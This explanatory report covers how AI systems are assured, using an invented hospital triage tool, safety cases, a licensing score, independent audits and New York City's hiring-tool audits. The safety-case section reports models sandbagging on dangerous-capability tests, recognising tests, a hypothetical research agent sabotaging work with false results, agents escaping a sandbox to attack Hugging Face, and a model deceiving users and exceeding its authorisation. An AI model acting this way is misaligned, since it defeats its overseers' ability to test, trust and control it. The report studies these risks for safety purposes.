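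An American case shows why a hospital should test a tool on its own patients. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the alert threshold studied, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Running the model silently for a few months could reveal a shortfall this large before any doctor relied on the alerts.

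Silent running is worse at confirming small error rates. In three months, the hypothetical hospital would see about 50 urgent scans. The hospital would notice if the tool missed 20% of them, or about 10, but it could not reliably distinguish a 5% miss rate from an 8% one. Silent running also can't show whether radiologists will neglect scans labelled routine, because they never see the labels during the trial.

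A staged release can show the consequences of using the system before it is used everywhere. A hospital with four scanners could start with one, compare its waiting times with those of the other three, and expand only if the results met limits set in advance. Choosing the scanner at random would make the comparison fairer, although staff who work with all four might change their habits on the other three as well.

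Some harms, such as every bank rejecting the same applicants, appear only when nearly everyone uses a system. The early stages of a release can't reveal these harms, so someone has to track what happens to rejected applicants across the whole market as use spreads.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

After a system is released, patients, equipment, staff habits and the software itself can all change. Monitoring for these changes, called drift, works best when people set thresholds before they see the results, because it is easy to explain away a bad month afterwards.

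The hypothetical hospital's tool should mark about 98 scans a month as urgent, and the count would seldom fall below 70 or rise above 127 by chance. If a new scanner doubled the false alarms, the count would rise to about 181, and the hospital would notice within weeks. But if the tool started missing 30% of urgent scans instead of 5%, the count would fall by only about four a month, and nobody would notice.

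To detect misses, the hospital has to follow up the scans in the routine pile and count the urgent ones. It might investigate whenever it finds 7 or more misses among the 50 urgent scans in a quarter. If the tool still missed 5% of urgent scans, this rule would trigger a needless investigation in only about 1% of quarters. But if the miss rate rose to 15%, the rule would trigger an investigation in only 64% of quarters. A lower threshold would catch the problem sooner but cause more needless investigations.

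Feedback makes monitoring results harder to interpret. When only 15 of the 100 patients in the earlier example deteriorate, the hospital can't tell from that figure whether the warnings are useless or the treatment is working. It could compare death rates with those on similar wards that don't yet have the tool, which is another reason to release it in stages.

Few medical AI products seem to come with plans for this work. Konrad and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, which found that the documents for only 62 (9.0%) mentioned a prospective study for surveillance after release. The true share could be higher, since some companies may monitor their devices without mentioning it in these documents. But a hospital choosing a device can't rely on monitoring it has no record of.

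Monitoring protects people only if someone acts on the results. Konrad and colleagues want every organisation that uses AI for important decisions to set out in advance what would trigger withdrawal, who would decide and how quickly they would act. Withdrawal is easiest when the previous arrangement still works. In April 2025, OpenAI could return to an earlier version of GPT-4o after an update made the model too eager to please its users. A hospital may find withdrawing an AI system much harder if it has cut its radiology staff or if its radiologists have become less skilled at working without AI, as the doctors in the colonoscopy study did.

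Switching off a tool that reads medical scans does nothing for patients it has already affected. If a hospital learned in June that the tool had been misreading scans from one machine since March, it would need to find every scan from that machine that the tool had marked as routine, have radiologists reread them and contact the patients. It could do this only if it had kept a record of each output, the software version that produced it and what staff did next.

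## How is the evidence assembled into a case for use?

Suppose the invented hospital has tested its tool, watched radiologists use it, followed up some routine scans and planned its monitoring. Somebody still has to decide whether all this justifies switching the tool on. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind that decision as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety.

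A case for a passenger lift might start with the top claim that the lift is safe for eight people in an office building. The writers then divide this into sub-claims that someone can check, for example that the cable can carry the load and that a brake stops the car if the cable breaks. Each sub-claim rests on evidence, such as a load test. The writers also record their assumptions (nobody will use the lift for freight) and any reasons for doubt (the load test used a new cable). Finally, they must argue that the sub-claims together establish the top claim. In this example they don't, because the lift could still kill someone by moving with its doors open.

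### Why industries adopted safety cases

In July 1988, explosions and a fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen recommended that the operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case to the regulator, and Britain made this a legal requirement in 1992. Under the older approach, an operator could satisfy a list of detailed rules without explaining why its own platform was safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that aviation and nuclear power also use safety cases, and proposes them for the most capable general-purpose models.

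*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A case for the invented tool at one hospital therefore doesn't cover a second hospital with older scanners, even if the software is identical.

### A case for the invented tool

The hospital's top claim might be that the current version of the tool is acceptable for deciding the order in which radiologists read scans, provided that they read every scan within eight hours. Four sub-claims could support it:

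| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: the tool misses at most 5% of the hospital's urgent scans | It missed 10 of last year's 200 | The 95% interval runs up to 9.0% |
| Correction: radiologists catch its misses within eight hours | Waiting times, and the comparison with doctors on the same scans | The doctors also missed 4 of the tool's 10 misses |
| Follow-up: the hospital finds out about nearly all the misses | Patients' later records, and a reread sample of the routine pile | Some patients go to another hospital or die at home |
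| Drift: the hospital notices if the tool gets worse, and can stop using it | Quarterly counts of misses, with a limit set in advance | The limit would fail to detect a tripled miss rate in about a third of quarters |

The evidence doesn't support the accuracy claim as worded. The hospital could collect more scans or weaken the claim to a miss rate of at most 9%, which would mean up to 18 urgent scans a year in the routine pile. The evidence supports the weaker claim, but patients' safety would then depend more on radiologists catching the misses.

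The correction claim is also in doubt, because the doctors overlooked 4 of the tool's 10 misses when they sorted the same scans. Radiologists might catch more of these misses when the tool is in use, since a full reading may reveal more than quick sorting did. The hospital could test this by adding copies of scans the tool had missed to the radiologists' routine workload and counting how many they caught. But it knows of only 10 such scans, which is too few for a precise estimate.

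Follow-up is the weakest part of the case. Suppose radiologists reread 1,000 scans from the routine pile, leaving aside the 10 known misses, and find nothing urgent. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the pile, or about 56 scans, could still be urgent. Including the 10 known misses, the tool would then have missed 66 of 256 urgent scans, or 26%. Patients' later records make a figure that high unlikely, but only if most patients who get worse come back to the same hospital. Rereading about 4,900 scans without finding anything urgent would lower the possible number of hidden misses from 56 to about 10, and would take radiologists roughly 400 hours. That time would be well spent, since the accuracy and drift claims also depend on the hospital finding the misses.

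The argument also has a gap, because none of the four sub-claims covers the tool's 990 false alarms a year, which could delay urgent patients by filling the front of the queue. As with the lift doors, all four sub-claims could be true and the top claim still false. The hospital needs a fifth sub-claim about how long urgent patients wait, which it could support with waiting times recorded during a staged release.

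### Putting a number on confidence

If a hospital director is 95% confident in each of the four sub-claims in a case like this, the chance that all four are true could be anywhere from 80% to 95%, depending on how the sub-claims are related. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 81%, but that is correct only if the sub-claims are independent. These clearly aren't, because undiscovered misses would undermine several of them at once. With 20 sub-claims at 95% each, the range is 0% to 95%.

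Multiplying also penalises full disclosure. If the hospital adds the missing sub-claim about waiting times and is 95% confident in that too, the product falls from 81% to 77%, although the case has improved. A supplier could raise its score by leaving a hazard out. Multiplying also hides the difference between measurement and opinion. A 95% interval for a miss rate comes from counting scans, while 95% confidence that radiologists will respect the eight-hour limit on a busy Friday is somebody's opinion.

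*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls the calculation of confidence "very much a research topic". It says that in many situations engineers deal with doubts until they no longer consider them significant, then describe their confidence with a word such as "adequate".

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby built this search for doubts into *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method they developed partly because they saw traditional cases working poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning. They want arguments to be mostly deductive, so that the top claim follows if the sub-claims are true. That rule alone would have exposed the missing claim about waiting times. Case writers then search systematically for defeaters, or reasons to doubt a claim.

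A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false. If the tool had missed 30 of 100 urgent scans from one scanner, that would rebut a claim that it misses at most 5% of urgent scans from that scanner. An undercutting defeater is a reason to stop relying on the support for a claim, though the claim may still be true. If half the test scans had been in the tool's training data, the test result would no longer be good evidence of accuracy.

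Some engineers measure confidence by counting resolved defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that a "Baconian probability" records the number resolved alongside the total, so 8|10 means eight of ten are resolved. The measure doesn't define how much each resolved defeater should increase confidence. A case with 39 of 40 resolved looks better than one with 8 of 10, but the remaining defeater could be a serious one, such as nobody following up the routine pile. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measure can capture confidence, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024).

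Some doubts remain after every effort to resolve them, and whoever approves the system has to accept these residual doubts openly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tried this on part of a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. There was a defeater against the claim that monitoring would detect every new kind of attack within a day. For the exercise, the researchers assumed that the remaining doubt was minor and concerned how fast monitoring would detect attacks, not whether it would. Assurance 2.0 allows an assessor to set such a doubt aside when weighing the evidence, but the researchers found that practitioners have to set their own thresholds for the system and the risk at hand. The director still has to use her judgment, but she now knows exactly which doubts she is accepting.

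### Does writing a case blind its authors?

In September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the case had failed to deal with the danger that caused the fire. The people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for some 30 years, and they treated the case largely as paperwork.

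In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson concluded from such failures that people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She thought engineers should look for ways the system could cause harm, as they do in a hazard analysis.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, and he proposed calling them "risk cases" to change what their authors look for. Assurance 2.0 goes further by having people write counter-cases, which argue that the system is unacceptable. At the invented hospital, a radiologist who dislikes the tool could write one. She would probably think of the false alarms quickly, since she would have to dismiss them.

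These replies are only partly convincing. A team under pressure to launch can list defeaters it already knows how to answer and leave out one that would stop the project. An independent reviewer has less reason to do so. Researchers could also test whether counter-cases reduce bias by planting a serious flaw in a case, asking some engineers to review it as usual and others to write a counter-case, and comparing how many in each group find the flaw. Until someone shows a clear benefit, a better sign of a genuine search for defeaters is that it led people to change the system or restrict its use.

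### Safety cases for the most capable models

The UK's AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, did much to bring safety cases into AI. Its definition of a safety case, which Anthropic adopted in 2024, requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" and to concern a particular use in a particular setting. Anthropic used the definition to sketch arguments about future models and warned that a full case could run to hundreds of pages. It thought that mathematically guaranteeing an AI system's safety was probably infeasible, but said a case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe.

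Researchers at the UK institute sketched another such argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work by reporting false results. Developers would train the agent through debate. The case depends on four claims: that the agent has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest in use, and that the setting it works in can tolerate some errors. Developers can measure the agent's skill at debate fairly directly, but it is much harder to show that this skill makes the agent honest, because judges may reward arguments that merely sound good.

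It is easier to argue that a model can't cause serious harm even when someone asks it to. If expert testers try hard to get a model to carry out a damaging cyberattack and it fails every time, that is decent evidence that it can't. But a model may fail such a test even though it has the ability. According to research that Konrad and colleagues cite, models can selectively underperform on tests of dangerous abilities when someone prompts or trains them to. In another study they cite, Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

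Arguments from inability also stop working once a model becomes capable enough, and the developer then has to show that its safeguards hold. OpenAI learned this in July 2026, when its agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 28 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said that each level of capability brings new kinds of complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

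The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, under the guidelines, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, use models from the training run to attack their own sandbox (the closed environment that is supposed to contain them), and keep transcripts where nobody can alter them. They should also track whether models recognise tests, and set limits at which training must stop. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior leaders would review the case, each with the power to veto the run, and that the managers in charge of training would be held accountable for it in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody responded to a high-priority alert in time.

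These practices are sensible, but a list of safeguards is not yet a safety case. For example, attacking a sandbox for a month provides evidence for the sub-claim that a model can't get out, but someone still has to assess how strong that evidence is for a model more capable than the one that did the attacking, and what happens if the sub-claim is false. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz called the guidelines a good aspirational list but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He worried about relying on a list of risks, which can't include those nobody has thought of. He also wanted OpenAI to count escape attempts as incidents even when safeguards stop them, which would provide much more evidence for a safety case than waiting for successful escapes.

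The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's later use inside or outside the company. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes and said that a model now needs a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to release. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the company has also brought in outside assessors to complement its safety cases.

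Safety cases are currently more useful for blocking a model's release than for justifying it. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it deceived users more than its predecessor did and went beyond what they had authorised. A few clear failures were enough for that decision. To justify a release, a developer has to argue that the model won't fail seriously in untested situations, and nobody can yet support that argument with anything close to the bound on catastrophe that Anthropic described. A safety case can reasonably support a narrower claim, for example that a particular model, with no internet access and with monitors running, is acceptable for a particular month of training.

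### Licensing a use with six yes-or-no answers

Long arguments are hard to compare. A regulator with cases from 40 hospitals would have to read 40 differently structured arguments, and the best-written one might not describe the safest tool. Konrad and colleagues propose a short standard form called Verification Coverage.

One proposal would license uses of AI rather than models, because the same model can be good at one task and bad at the next. It compares this with how a society authorises a surgeon. She has to show competence in a defined role, her results are reviewed, and her licence can be withdrawn, but nobody needs a theory of how her brain works. The proposal calls it a fallacy to make the use of a model depend on understanding its internals. One clinical study it cites found a gap of 53 percentage points between how well a model's internal activity revealed a hazard and how well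 its output reflected it. Knowing what a model represents internally is therefore no guarantee that the model will act on it.

The outputs still need checking, and Konrad and colleagues sort verifiers into three classes. Formal verifiers, such as proof assistants, give decisive answers within a fixed system of rules. Empirical verifiers, such as clinical trials and crash statistics, give probable answers from observation. Software test suites are also empirical verifiers because they are incomplete. Social-normative verifiers are institutions that review decisions about people's rights and opportunities, as in credit or criminal justice. The invented tool depends mainly on empirical verification.

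Each use then gets a 1 or a 0 on six components, depending on whether the component is present and well enough documented. The overall result is the lowest of the six:

VC = min(v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅, v₆)

A single 0 therefore withholds authorisation, however good the rest of the evidence is. The invented tool might score as follows:

| Component | Question | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | Does real use stay within the authorised use? | 1 | The hospital's logs show that the tool only sorts the kinds of scan it was approved for |
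| Verifier strength | Can someone check the outputs? | 1 | A radiologist reads every scan |
| Monitoring | Would the hospital detect failures and drift? | 1 | It counts misses each quarter against a fixed limit |
| Accountability | Is a named person or body responsible? | 1 | The head of radiology signs for the tool |
| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | 0 | Nobody tells patients that the tool exists |
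| Revocation | Are there set triggers and a procedure for withdrawal? | 1 | The hospital can return to reading scans in order of arrival |

The tool fails for lack of contestability, which the hospital's own assurance case didn't mention. If the hospital told patients about the tool and gave them someone to contact, those who fell ill after a routine label could report it, even from another hospital. This would be useful even if an appeal seems pointless for a scan that a radiologist will read within eight hours, because the reports would strengthen the follow-up claim, the weakest part of the assurance case, at very little cost.

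With this repaired, the tool scores 1 on all six components. The form's main defect is that none of them measures the tool's error rate, so a tool that misses 5% of urgent scans and one that misses 26% can both get six 1s. Konrad and colleagues intend the form to be used alongside capability scores, and they say that a use that passes may be considered but need not be approved. Even so, plans of very different quality can get a 1 on the same component. The hospital's monitoring gets a 1 although it would fail to detect a tripled miss rate in about a third of quarters. A hospital whose plan caught nearly every such change would also get a 1, so a buyer couldn't tell the two apart by their scores.

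Taking the lowest of six yes-or-no scores is also the same as requiring six yeses. Of the 64 possible profiles, only one passes. This strictness has a real advantage over a weighted average, because a supplier can't make up for having no withdrawal procedure with a very clear chain of responsibility. But it raises the stakes of every borderline score, and the proposal doesn't say exactly where the borderlines are. When Konrad and colleagues assess existing regimes themselves, they use high, medium and low instead:

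| Regime | Domain | Verifier | Monitoring | Accountability | Contestability | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | High | High | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Credit | High | Medium | Low | High | High | Medium |
| Employment | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Autonomous systems and infrastructure | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Criminal justice | Medium | Low | Low | High | Low | Low |

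If a low rating counts as 0, all five regimes fail, although a particular hospital or bank can do better than the rules require. If a medium rating also counts as 0, medicine fails on three components instead of one. The researchers assigned the ratings themselves, only as illustrations, and they say that Verification Coverage is not a validated universal score. Validating it would require checking whether independent assessors give the same use the same profile, and whether uses with six 1s later harm fewer people or get corrected faster than other uses.

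Some decisions, such as the choice between 38 and 41 months in prison, may have no convincing verifier. Konrad and colleagues accept that the form would then prevent a system from deciding alone and allow it only to support a named person who remains responsible. That is reasonable, provided somebody has measured whether that person does more than approve the system's recommendation.

Licensing only uses is harder when the danger comes from the model itself. Konrad and colleagues place the duty to verify on whoever builds a model into a consequential service, even if anyone can download that model. But a criminal who uses the same model to write an attack will not apply for authorisation. Some risks also arise before anyone puts a model to use. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so there was not yet any use by a hospital, bank or court to license.

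## What can an independent audit establish?

The hypothetical hospital wrote its own assurance case, and the tool's supplier wrote the brochure that persuaded the hospital to buy the tool. Both organisations want the tool to look good, and patients can't inspect the records behind either document. In an audit, someone independent of a system or organisation examines it against stated criteria. An audit can establish whether the claims in such documents are true, provided they are specific enough to check.

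*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) defines verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likely truth people can assess with evidence and arguments. A supplier's statement that "before release, we tested version 3 on scans from twelve hospitals and it missed 5% of the urgent ones" qualifies, because an auditor could find that there were only nine hospitals, that the supplier tested version 2, or that the tool missed 8%. "We take patient safety seriously" hardly qualifies, because almost no record could contradict it.

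The 2020 report describes ways to check claims through institutions (such as audits and rewards for reporting flaws), software (such as logs) and hardware (such as chips that produce proof of what they ran). It compares AI with air travel, where passengers rely on laws, technology and inspections rather than on a manufacturer's publicity. It acknowledges that nobody can verify every important claim, and that governments still have to give developers reasons to behave well.

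### What an auditor does

Suppose the invented hospital claims that its tool missed 10 of last year's 200 urgent scans, and hires an auditor to check. She needs criteria, in this case the hospital's definition of "urgent" and its rules for counting a miss. She needs access to the scans, the tool and the staff. She also needs records of each output, the software version that produced it and what later happened to the patient.

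The auditor would first confirm which version was running. Then she would choose a random sample of routine scans herself, have an outside panel read them, and check that every scan the panel judged urgent was on the hospital's list of misses. She would also ask whether anyone had removed difficult cases from the count. After giving the hospital a chance to correct factual errors, she might conclude that its count was accurate for that year and that version. Her opinion wouldn't cover a later version or another hospital, or whether missing 5% of urgent scans is acceptable.

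This is mainly an audit of outputs. An auditor can also examine the whole system or the organisation that uses it, and each kind of audit can miss problems that another would find:

| Audit of | What the auditor examines | Possible finding at the invented hospital | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | A sample of results | The tool missed 14 urgent scans, not 10 | The cause of the misses |
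| The system | The model, its settings and its data | The supplier trained the tool on half of its test scans | Radiologists leave the routine pile until morning |
| The organisation | People, procedures and decisions | Nobody has looked at the quarterly counts since March | The tool misreads scans from one machine |

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that audits of the companies behind the most capable models should cover the whole organisation. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor's correct findings about one part of a company lead her to a wrong conclusion about the whole. A company may run many models, and the auditor may see only the best-behaved one. The company may change a filter or give the model a new tool after she leaves. Components that are safe separately can be dangerous together. The company may also protect its public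 product well but store the model itself where a thief could copy it and run it without safeguards.

Auditors can rarely read every record, so what they find depends heavily on who chooses the sample. Suppose a company skipped a required safety check on 50 of its 1,000 software updates. An auditor who picks 60 updates at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 50. If the company skipped only 5 checks, her chance falls to about 27%. If the company picks the 60 updates, she may find none, because the company can leave out every update that skipped the check.

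### Four levels of assurance

"An independent auditor found no serious problems" could describe three weeks of sending questions to a chatbot or a year of reading internal records. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference visible. Their rough cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are included here:

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor still assumes | Cost |
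|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, and a few private documents | Most of what the company says is true | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Several months or more | Some of the system's internals, safety documents, decision records and staff interviews | The sampled areas are representative, and the company isn't actively deceiving her | $1 million or more |
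| 3. High | Several years | All models, and authority to examine any process or decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware tests and unannounced inspections | Nobody has a way of evading the checks that their designers didn't know about | Several million dollars a year |

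At the first level, an auditor might report that in three weeks she found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. She could notice glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents, but she could not tell whether staff do what the documents describe. At the second level, she could repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that it followed its release procedure. This could reveal carelessness or selective reporting, but probably not a sophisticated fraud. The third level should expose most concealment. The fourth is meant to satisfy even someone who expects the company to cheat, such as a rival government that has signed a treaty on AI.

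The first level matches the best current practice, though some other professions would not count an examination at this level as an audit. The researchers recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth levels were not yet feasible in January 2026, when the researchers made these recommendations.

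The levels make audits more comparable because readers can see how hard each auditor looked, but two auditors at the same level can still use different criteria. The levels also don't measure what share of the faults an auditor finds. To measure that, researchers could plant 20 faults in a company's records, with its consent, and count how many a team working at each level finds. Without such tests, it is only a reasonable assumption that a second-level audit catches much more than a first-level one.

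### How access limits the findings

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine and modify the model's internal workings. Outside-the-box access covers information about how developers built and use the system, such as training data, documentation and the developers' own test results.

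With black-box access, the auditor can measure the invented tool's error rate on 2,000 new scans, but finding rare failures is slow because she has to guess which scans might cause them. With white-box access, she can calculate which small changes to a scan would push the tool towards the wrong label. White-box access to a language model would also let her retrain it slightly to see whether it still has a dangerous ability that its developer trained it not to show. Neither kind of access would necessarily reveal that the supplier's test scans were in the training data, so she also needs the list of training scans.

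The access an auditor needs depends on the claim being checked. Someone checking whether a benefits system treated last month's claimants correctly may learn more from those claimants' files than from the model's internals. Someone checking a claim that a model can't help with a cyberattack needs much more access. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors who want to establish the worst a system could do should test versions without safeguards, because the safeguards might fail.

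Companies have good reason to worry about sharing such material, since a leaked model could be copied or misused. Companies discussing a merger limit a similar risk by using "clean teams", people who may read the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. An AI company could similarly have auditors work on its premises, on computers it monitors. But it shouldn't be able to watch the tests themselves, because it could then prepare its models for the next audit.

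A secure enclave, a protected area of a chip, can keep the company's and the auditor's secrets from each other. The company puts in its model, the auditor puts in questions, and only the agreed results come out. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried this with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditors can.

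### Proving which model ran

An audit of version 3 is of little use if the hospital is running version 4, or if someone has altered the records. Cryptography and special hardware can help with both problems.

A tamper-evident log uses a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. Changing a single character of the file produces a different code. Each entry in the log includes the code of the entry before it. If someone at the invented hospital later changed an output from "routine" to "urgent", that entry's code would no longer match the one stored in the next entry. That person could recalculate every later code, so the hospital should send the latest code to the auditor each day. She could then detect any later change to the entries that code covers, but not an entry that was false from the start or a scan that nobody logged.

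The simplest way to check which model is running is to compare outputs. The auditor could keep 500 scans and the audited version's scores for them, then run the same scans through the hospital's tool every month. If the software is reproducible, any different score shows that something has changed. But identical scores don't rule out a change. An update that affected 1% of scans would have less than a 1% chance of leaving all 500 scores unchanged, while one that affected 0.1% would have about a 61% chance.

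Hardware can give more direct evidence. In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement containing a hash of the software it has loaded, and the auditor compares this with the hash of the version she examined. She has to trust the chip's maker and assume that nobody has tampered with the chip. A cryptographic proof can remove the need to trust the hardware. The supplier publishes a value that commits it to one model, then attaches to each output a proof that this model produced it from the given input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model. But for large models, producing such proofs takes far more computation than producing the outputs.

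Proof of an output's origin reliably links the output to the evidence about the model version that produced it, but it does not show that the output is correct. For example, a perfect proof could establish that version 3 of a model marked a particular scan as routine at 9:14 on March 3, even though the scan shows a bleed.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed employers in the city to use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results online and tell candidates about the tool.

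The auditor calculates a group's impact ratio by dividing the rate at which the tool selects its members by the highest rate for any group. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US regulators use a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. The city's law doesn't set a pass mark, and Yorke found that British and EU rules often don't either.

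Employers and others published only nineteen audits in the first six months, according to a count cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that hundreds of hours of searching had turned up 116 by November 2024. These covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report says that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which is often automated. The researchers knew of no public collection of audits kept by the city, and some employers or auditors replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

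These figures can't show how many employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that says it gives the score and the interview equal weight needs no audit, and an outsider can't easily check that claim. Researchers have called this "null compliance", because the absence of an audit doesn't show whether the employer broke the law.

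Even an accurate audit could give the wrong impression. For tools that score candidates, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of them are men, women get interviews at 43% of the men's rate.

Missing data can also hide a low ratio. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, which gives a ratio of 0.9. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If the tool selected 60 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women in this group, the true ratio for all 1,000 applicants is 0.77. Gerchick and colleagues found that the ratios for many tools could fall below 0.8, depending on what the missing data contained.

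*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law also leaves the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors interviewed for another study worried that employers could exploit this freedom by choosing favourable data.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement of the law and called it "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in 32 published audits in which city officials had found one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied largely on complaints, but 75% of the test complaints about hiring tools that the Comptroller's staff phoned in to its hotline never reached the right department. That department agreed to most of the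 recommendations, which include training staff and, where appropriate, having employers demonstrate their tools.

The law has produced some useful information, because employers published audit results that Gerchick and colleagues could combine into one dataset. But the audits can't establish whether discrimination has fallen. Most of the law's weaknesses were not statistical, and a public register of audits and a clear test of who needs one would have fixed several of them.

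### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The company under examination usually chooses and pays its auditor. If the auditor reports too many problems, the company can hire someone else next year. This arrangement can distort audits, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that these auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

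The researchers changed the arrangement for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. This is strong evidence that better incentives can make audits more honest and more useful. But the safety of an AI system is harder to measure than pollution, so repeating an AI auditor's work would cost more and leave more room for honest disagreement.

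Brundage and colleagues recommend similar protections for AI. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, wait before moving to or from a company they audit, and avoid depending on one client for most of their income. At the third level, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit. The researchers also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees financial auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation. Several of the researchers work for organisations that assess AI and might gain from wider auditing, which is a reason to test their proposals but not to dismiss them.

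An independent auditor can still be incompetent. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify an organisation's AI management system, including the competence of their auditors. A management system, which has its own standard, ISO/IEC 42001, is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation controls its use of AI. An auditor could be well qualified to check these procedures but unable to tell whether a triage tool was trained on its test data.

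Two California bills introduced in 2025 proposed different ways to oversee AI auditors. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with the state and allowing the public to report their misconduct. SB 813, in its original form, proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and give developers of certified models some legal protection. This protection would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

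### What the law requires

Most current rules for high-impact uses require testing or self-assessment rather than an independent audit. Under M-25-21, US federal agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, in conditions that reflect the expected use. If a supplier won't share the model, the agency can test it by sending queries and observing the outputs (black-box access). Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must also review the impact assessment. The reviewer may well spot mistakes, but works for the agency that wants to use the system.

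The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a provider can put a high-risk system on the market. For most of the uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit, the provider does this assessment itself. An outside body must assess some biometric systems and, under the EU's separate medical device rules, many medical devices, which would probably include the invented tool. In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that its safety laws already cover.

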